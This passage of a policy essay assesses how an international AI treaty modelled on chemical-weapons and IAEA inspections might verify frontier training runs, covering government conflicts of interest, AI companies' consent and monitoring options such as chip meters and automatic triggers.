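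The earlier example of a 90-day training run shows how the conflict might arise. The developer's declaration left 66 million chip-hours unexplained. Suppose the authority asks about them and learns that the developer used them for a classified military project. If officials report the gap to the international body without an explanation, rival governments will ask questions the officials cannot answer. If they adjust the figures, they send a false declaration. If they ask the defence ministry for permission to explain, it will probably refuse. The treaty fails to reveal what it was meant to, even though no company has lied to the authority and none of the officials is corrupt.

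Most of the pressure would be less dramatic. A ministry might accept a vague answer, set a generous threshold or understaff the inspection unit. When the US Commerce Department restricted chemical inspections in 2000, it was short of money and wanted to protect business secrets. A government could slow AI inspections for the same reasons, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a shortage of money was the real reason.

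In the extreme case, Syria's authority under Assad dealt with the OPCW for years while part of the weapons programme stayed hidden, and it became useful only after the government fell. Other states should therefore not treat an authority's willingness to hold meetings and answer letters as evidence that its government is complying. Syria was a dictatorship using banned weapons in a civil war, so its example does not predict how an American or French office would behave. But it shows how much depends on independent evidence. OPCW chemists could challenge Syria's declaration partly because they had samples, while inspectors dealing with an equally dishonest AI authority might have only the logs it gave them.

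As Wasil points out, Russia also shielded Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could veto any sanctions against themselves for breaking an AI treaty.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in practice, offers a reply based on China's civil nuclear industry. IAEA inspectors work there with two Chinese nuclear bodies, both of which belong to ministries under Communist Party control. The essay accepts that truly independent regulators are unrealistic in China, but argues that competent and transparent ones are realistic and that the nuclear arrangement could be a useful precedent. The precedent is narrow because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for IAEA inspection and keeps its weapons plants outside the system. Its experience suggests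 that officials without independence can host inspectors properly at sites where the state has nothing to hide.

Governments also have their own reasons to control AI companies, since a model that escapes or that criminals obtain may harm its home country first. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks in June 2026, so a government that values an industry can still act against one of its leading firms. But wanting to prevent accidents, theft and misuse gives a government little reason to tell a rival how advanced its country's best model is. A treaty would need the national office mainly to inform other states, and an office that regulates strictly at home could still give them unreliable information.

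Daley describes when governments might want to exchange such information. Two rivals could both gain from advance notice of each other's large training runs if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. A leader that thought its lead might prove decisive would have no reason to take part. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), writing about autonomous weapons, argues that verification has required mutual trust at a time when both sides felt vulnerable, and that this opportunity closed some time after the Cold War. That may be too pessimistic, since Rugaber and colleagues also report that in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The channel is far less demanding than inspections, but it shows that both governments see some danger in telling each other nothing.

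### Government projects

A system that relied only on company declarations would miss models that governments built themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention formally covers governments' own work, because its ban applies to armies and each state must declare its own Schedule 1 laboratories. Existing AI rules are weaker here. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could also move a company's best researchers and chips into a classified programme. The company would then accurately declare less compute, but its declarations would not cover the programme.

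A treaty could close part of the gap by requiring declarations from every owner of a large cluster, public or private. Even a defence ministry has to buy chips and electricity, and the sellers' records would help to reveal a large project. But governments would resist inspections at these sites. Daley notes that a visit could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which facilities support its security services. The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that didn't exempt military clusters, but an exemption would let them move their most dangerous work to exempt sites.

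The best partial remedy is to rely less on the national authority's reports. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares each state's reports with its own inspection results and with outside information, such as trade data and news. The agency's database of public sources takes in new material twice a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. Whistle-blowers could provide another source. These methods might well expose a secret data centre, but they would be less likely to show what the military was training inside it. This conflict of interest is the most serious objection to the chemical model, because better technical checks would not remove a government's reasons to hide its own projects.

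### Whether AI companies would consent

AI companies lack the chemical industry's main reasons for accepting a treaty. An AI treaty would regulate their most valuable products, whereas the Convention banned weapons that chemical companies no longer made. American chemical exporters also stood to lose trade in 1997 if their government refused to join the Convention, and AI companies face no such loss.

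Their public statements in 2026 have nevertheless been favourable. At the Security Council meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common international standards and quick incident reporting. Amodei called for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify one another's compliance.

On 9 November several companies and governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight, and provides for independent evaluation. This is close to the chemical system's division of work, although the declaration creates no inspectorate and does not oblige governments to set up new authorities. The developers make a weaker promise to support outside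 evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company could meet it by continuing what it already does.

The signatories also represent a much smaller share of their industry than the companies at the 1989 Canberra conference, which had about 95 per cent of the world's chemical capacity. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six states as signatories. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed. The Dutch government's version also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

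Google and Meta did sign an American agreement six weeks earlier. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each promised internal controls and an independent external auditor, but a committee of the company's own board would read the auditor's reports. The text says that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

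Draft laws are a better test of a company's consent than declarations, because the company has to say which powers it would accept. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would require developers to undergo regular outside evaluations. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers would have 72 hours to report it.

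*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

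Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape their developers' control. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the clause overriding some state laws. Still, a chemical company cannot choose or pay its OPCW inspectors, and this draft suggests that even a developer known for supporting regulation wants more control over outside scrutiny than chemical companies have.

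AI companies do share the chemical industry's wish to see competitors bound by the same rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell short, arguing that such promises do not work when competitors make none. Sofi cites the Centre for the Governance of AI's response that, by this logic, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation. Chemical companies made a similar push in 1991, asking for inspections of a wider range of plants, partly so that foreign firms would share the burden.

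An American company can get uniform rules at home from a weak federal law that replaces state rules. It needs a treaty only if it wants to bind Chinese developers too, and a treaty would bring in international inspectors. AI companies would probably accept declarations, incident reports and evaluators they helped to choose. They are less likely to accept inspectors who can go where they want during a training run, unless a law or a threat to their sales forces them to.

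An AI treaty would be harder to pass without the developers' consent, but it could still pass. Governments can regulate companies that object, and industry support did not secure enough Senate votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, when the Clinton administration called off the planned vote. The companies' position matters most in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based and the government currently prefers voluntary commitments.

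### Nuclear-style monitoring, chip meters and automatic triggers

Each of the main alternatives to the chemical system repairs some of these weaknesses.

| Alternative | What it would repair | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style inspectorate with continuous monitoring | Long gaps between visits, and discovery after a run has ended | Undeclared sites, leaks of secrets, and states that refuse access |
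| Checks built into chips | Reliance on figures from companies and national authorities | Older chips, more efficient training methods, and tampering by states |
| Automatic triggers for inspection | States' reluctance to accuse one another | False alarms, and disputes over how sensitive the triggers should be |

The OPCW's founders took the IAEA as a model, as Wasil and colleagues note, but the IAEA monitors its sites much more closely than the OPCW does. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at some 1,300 facilities and leaves cameras and seals in place between visits. At a data centre, the equivalent would be meters reporting power use and network traffic throughout a training run. Inspectors could then question an unexpected surge before the developer had a finished model to copy.

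This kind of inspectorate would still need governments to cooperate. The IAEA began investigating Iran's secret nuclear programme only after Iranian whistle-blowers revealed it, and the agency has no power to punish a state. Sanctions helped to produce a deal with strict inspections, but the United States left it in 2018. Krawec examined 24 IAEA verification tools and gave a low feasibility rating to the AI version of one of the most basic, a complete inventory of the hardware at each site. That inventory would need an international body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

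Checks built into chips could reduce the need to trust either the developer or its government. In one design Ansari describes, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would count operations and stop when an allowance ran out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on an Nvidia H100. The chip could report that a developer had stayed within its limit without revealing the model.

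Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were also the least developed. Chip meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could cross dangerous thresholds in 2027 or 2028. Chips without meters would stay in use for years, and a state with good laboratories might defeat the meters on other chips. China would also have reason to distrust a meter designed by an American company. Ansari recommends chips that show signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, because tamper-proof chips are unrealistic.

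Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the disuse of challenge inspections on states' reluctance to accuse a country that has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would avoid this problem but could produce many false alarms. Thirty sites reporting daily would produce almost 11,000 reports a year. If one per cent were false alarms, they would cause about 110 inspections, more than half the number the OPCW carries out at chemical sites in a year. A rate of 0.1 per cent would cause about 11. Ansari found no published estimate of the false-alarm rate for checks based on power use.

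Governments would therefore argue about how sensitive the trigger should be rather than whom to accuse. Daley recalls a similar dispute in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a full ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspection. A state could also refuse entry after an alarm, though its refusal would at least be public.

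Combining these methods would be stronger than using any one alone. Continuous monitoring could begin with the power and billing records that data centres already keep, chip meters could be added when they were ready, and inspectors could use automatic triggers to decide where to go. This would overcome much of what makes chemical inspections slow and infrequent, but it would not oblige a government to admit inspectors to a military data centre.

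Governments could test these methods before agreeing on a treaty, as they did with chemical inspections in the 1980s. Daley points to a group of scientific experts who spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty, but argues that AI needs much shorter testing cycles. Companies, chip makers and independent scientists could measure what each method detects, how much it reveals and how quickly it gives a warning. The first trial would need only one data centre with a willing operator, and could start by measuring the false-alarm rate.
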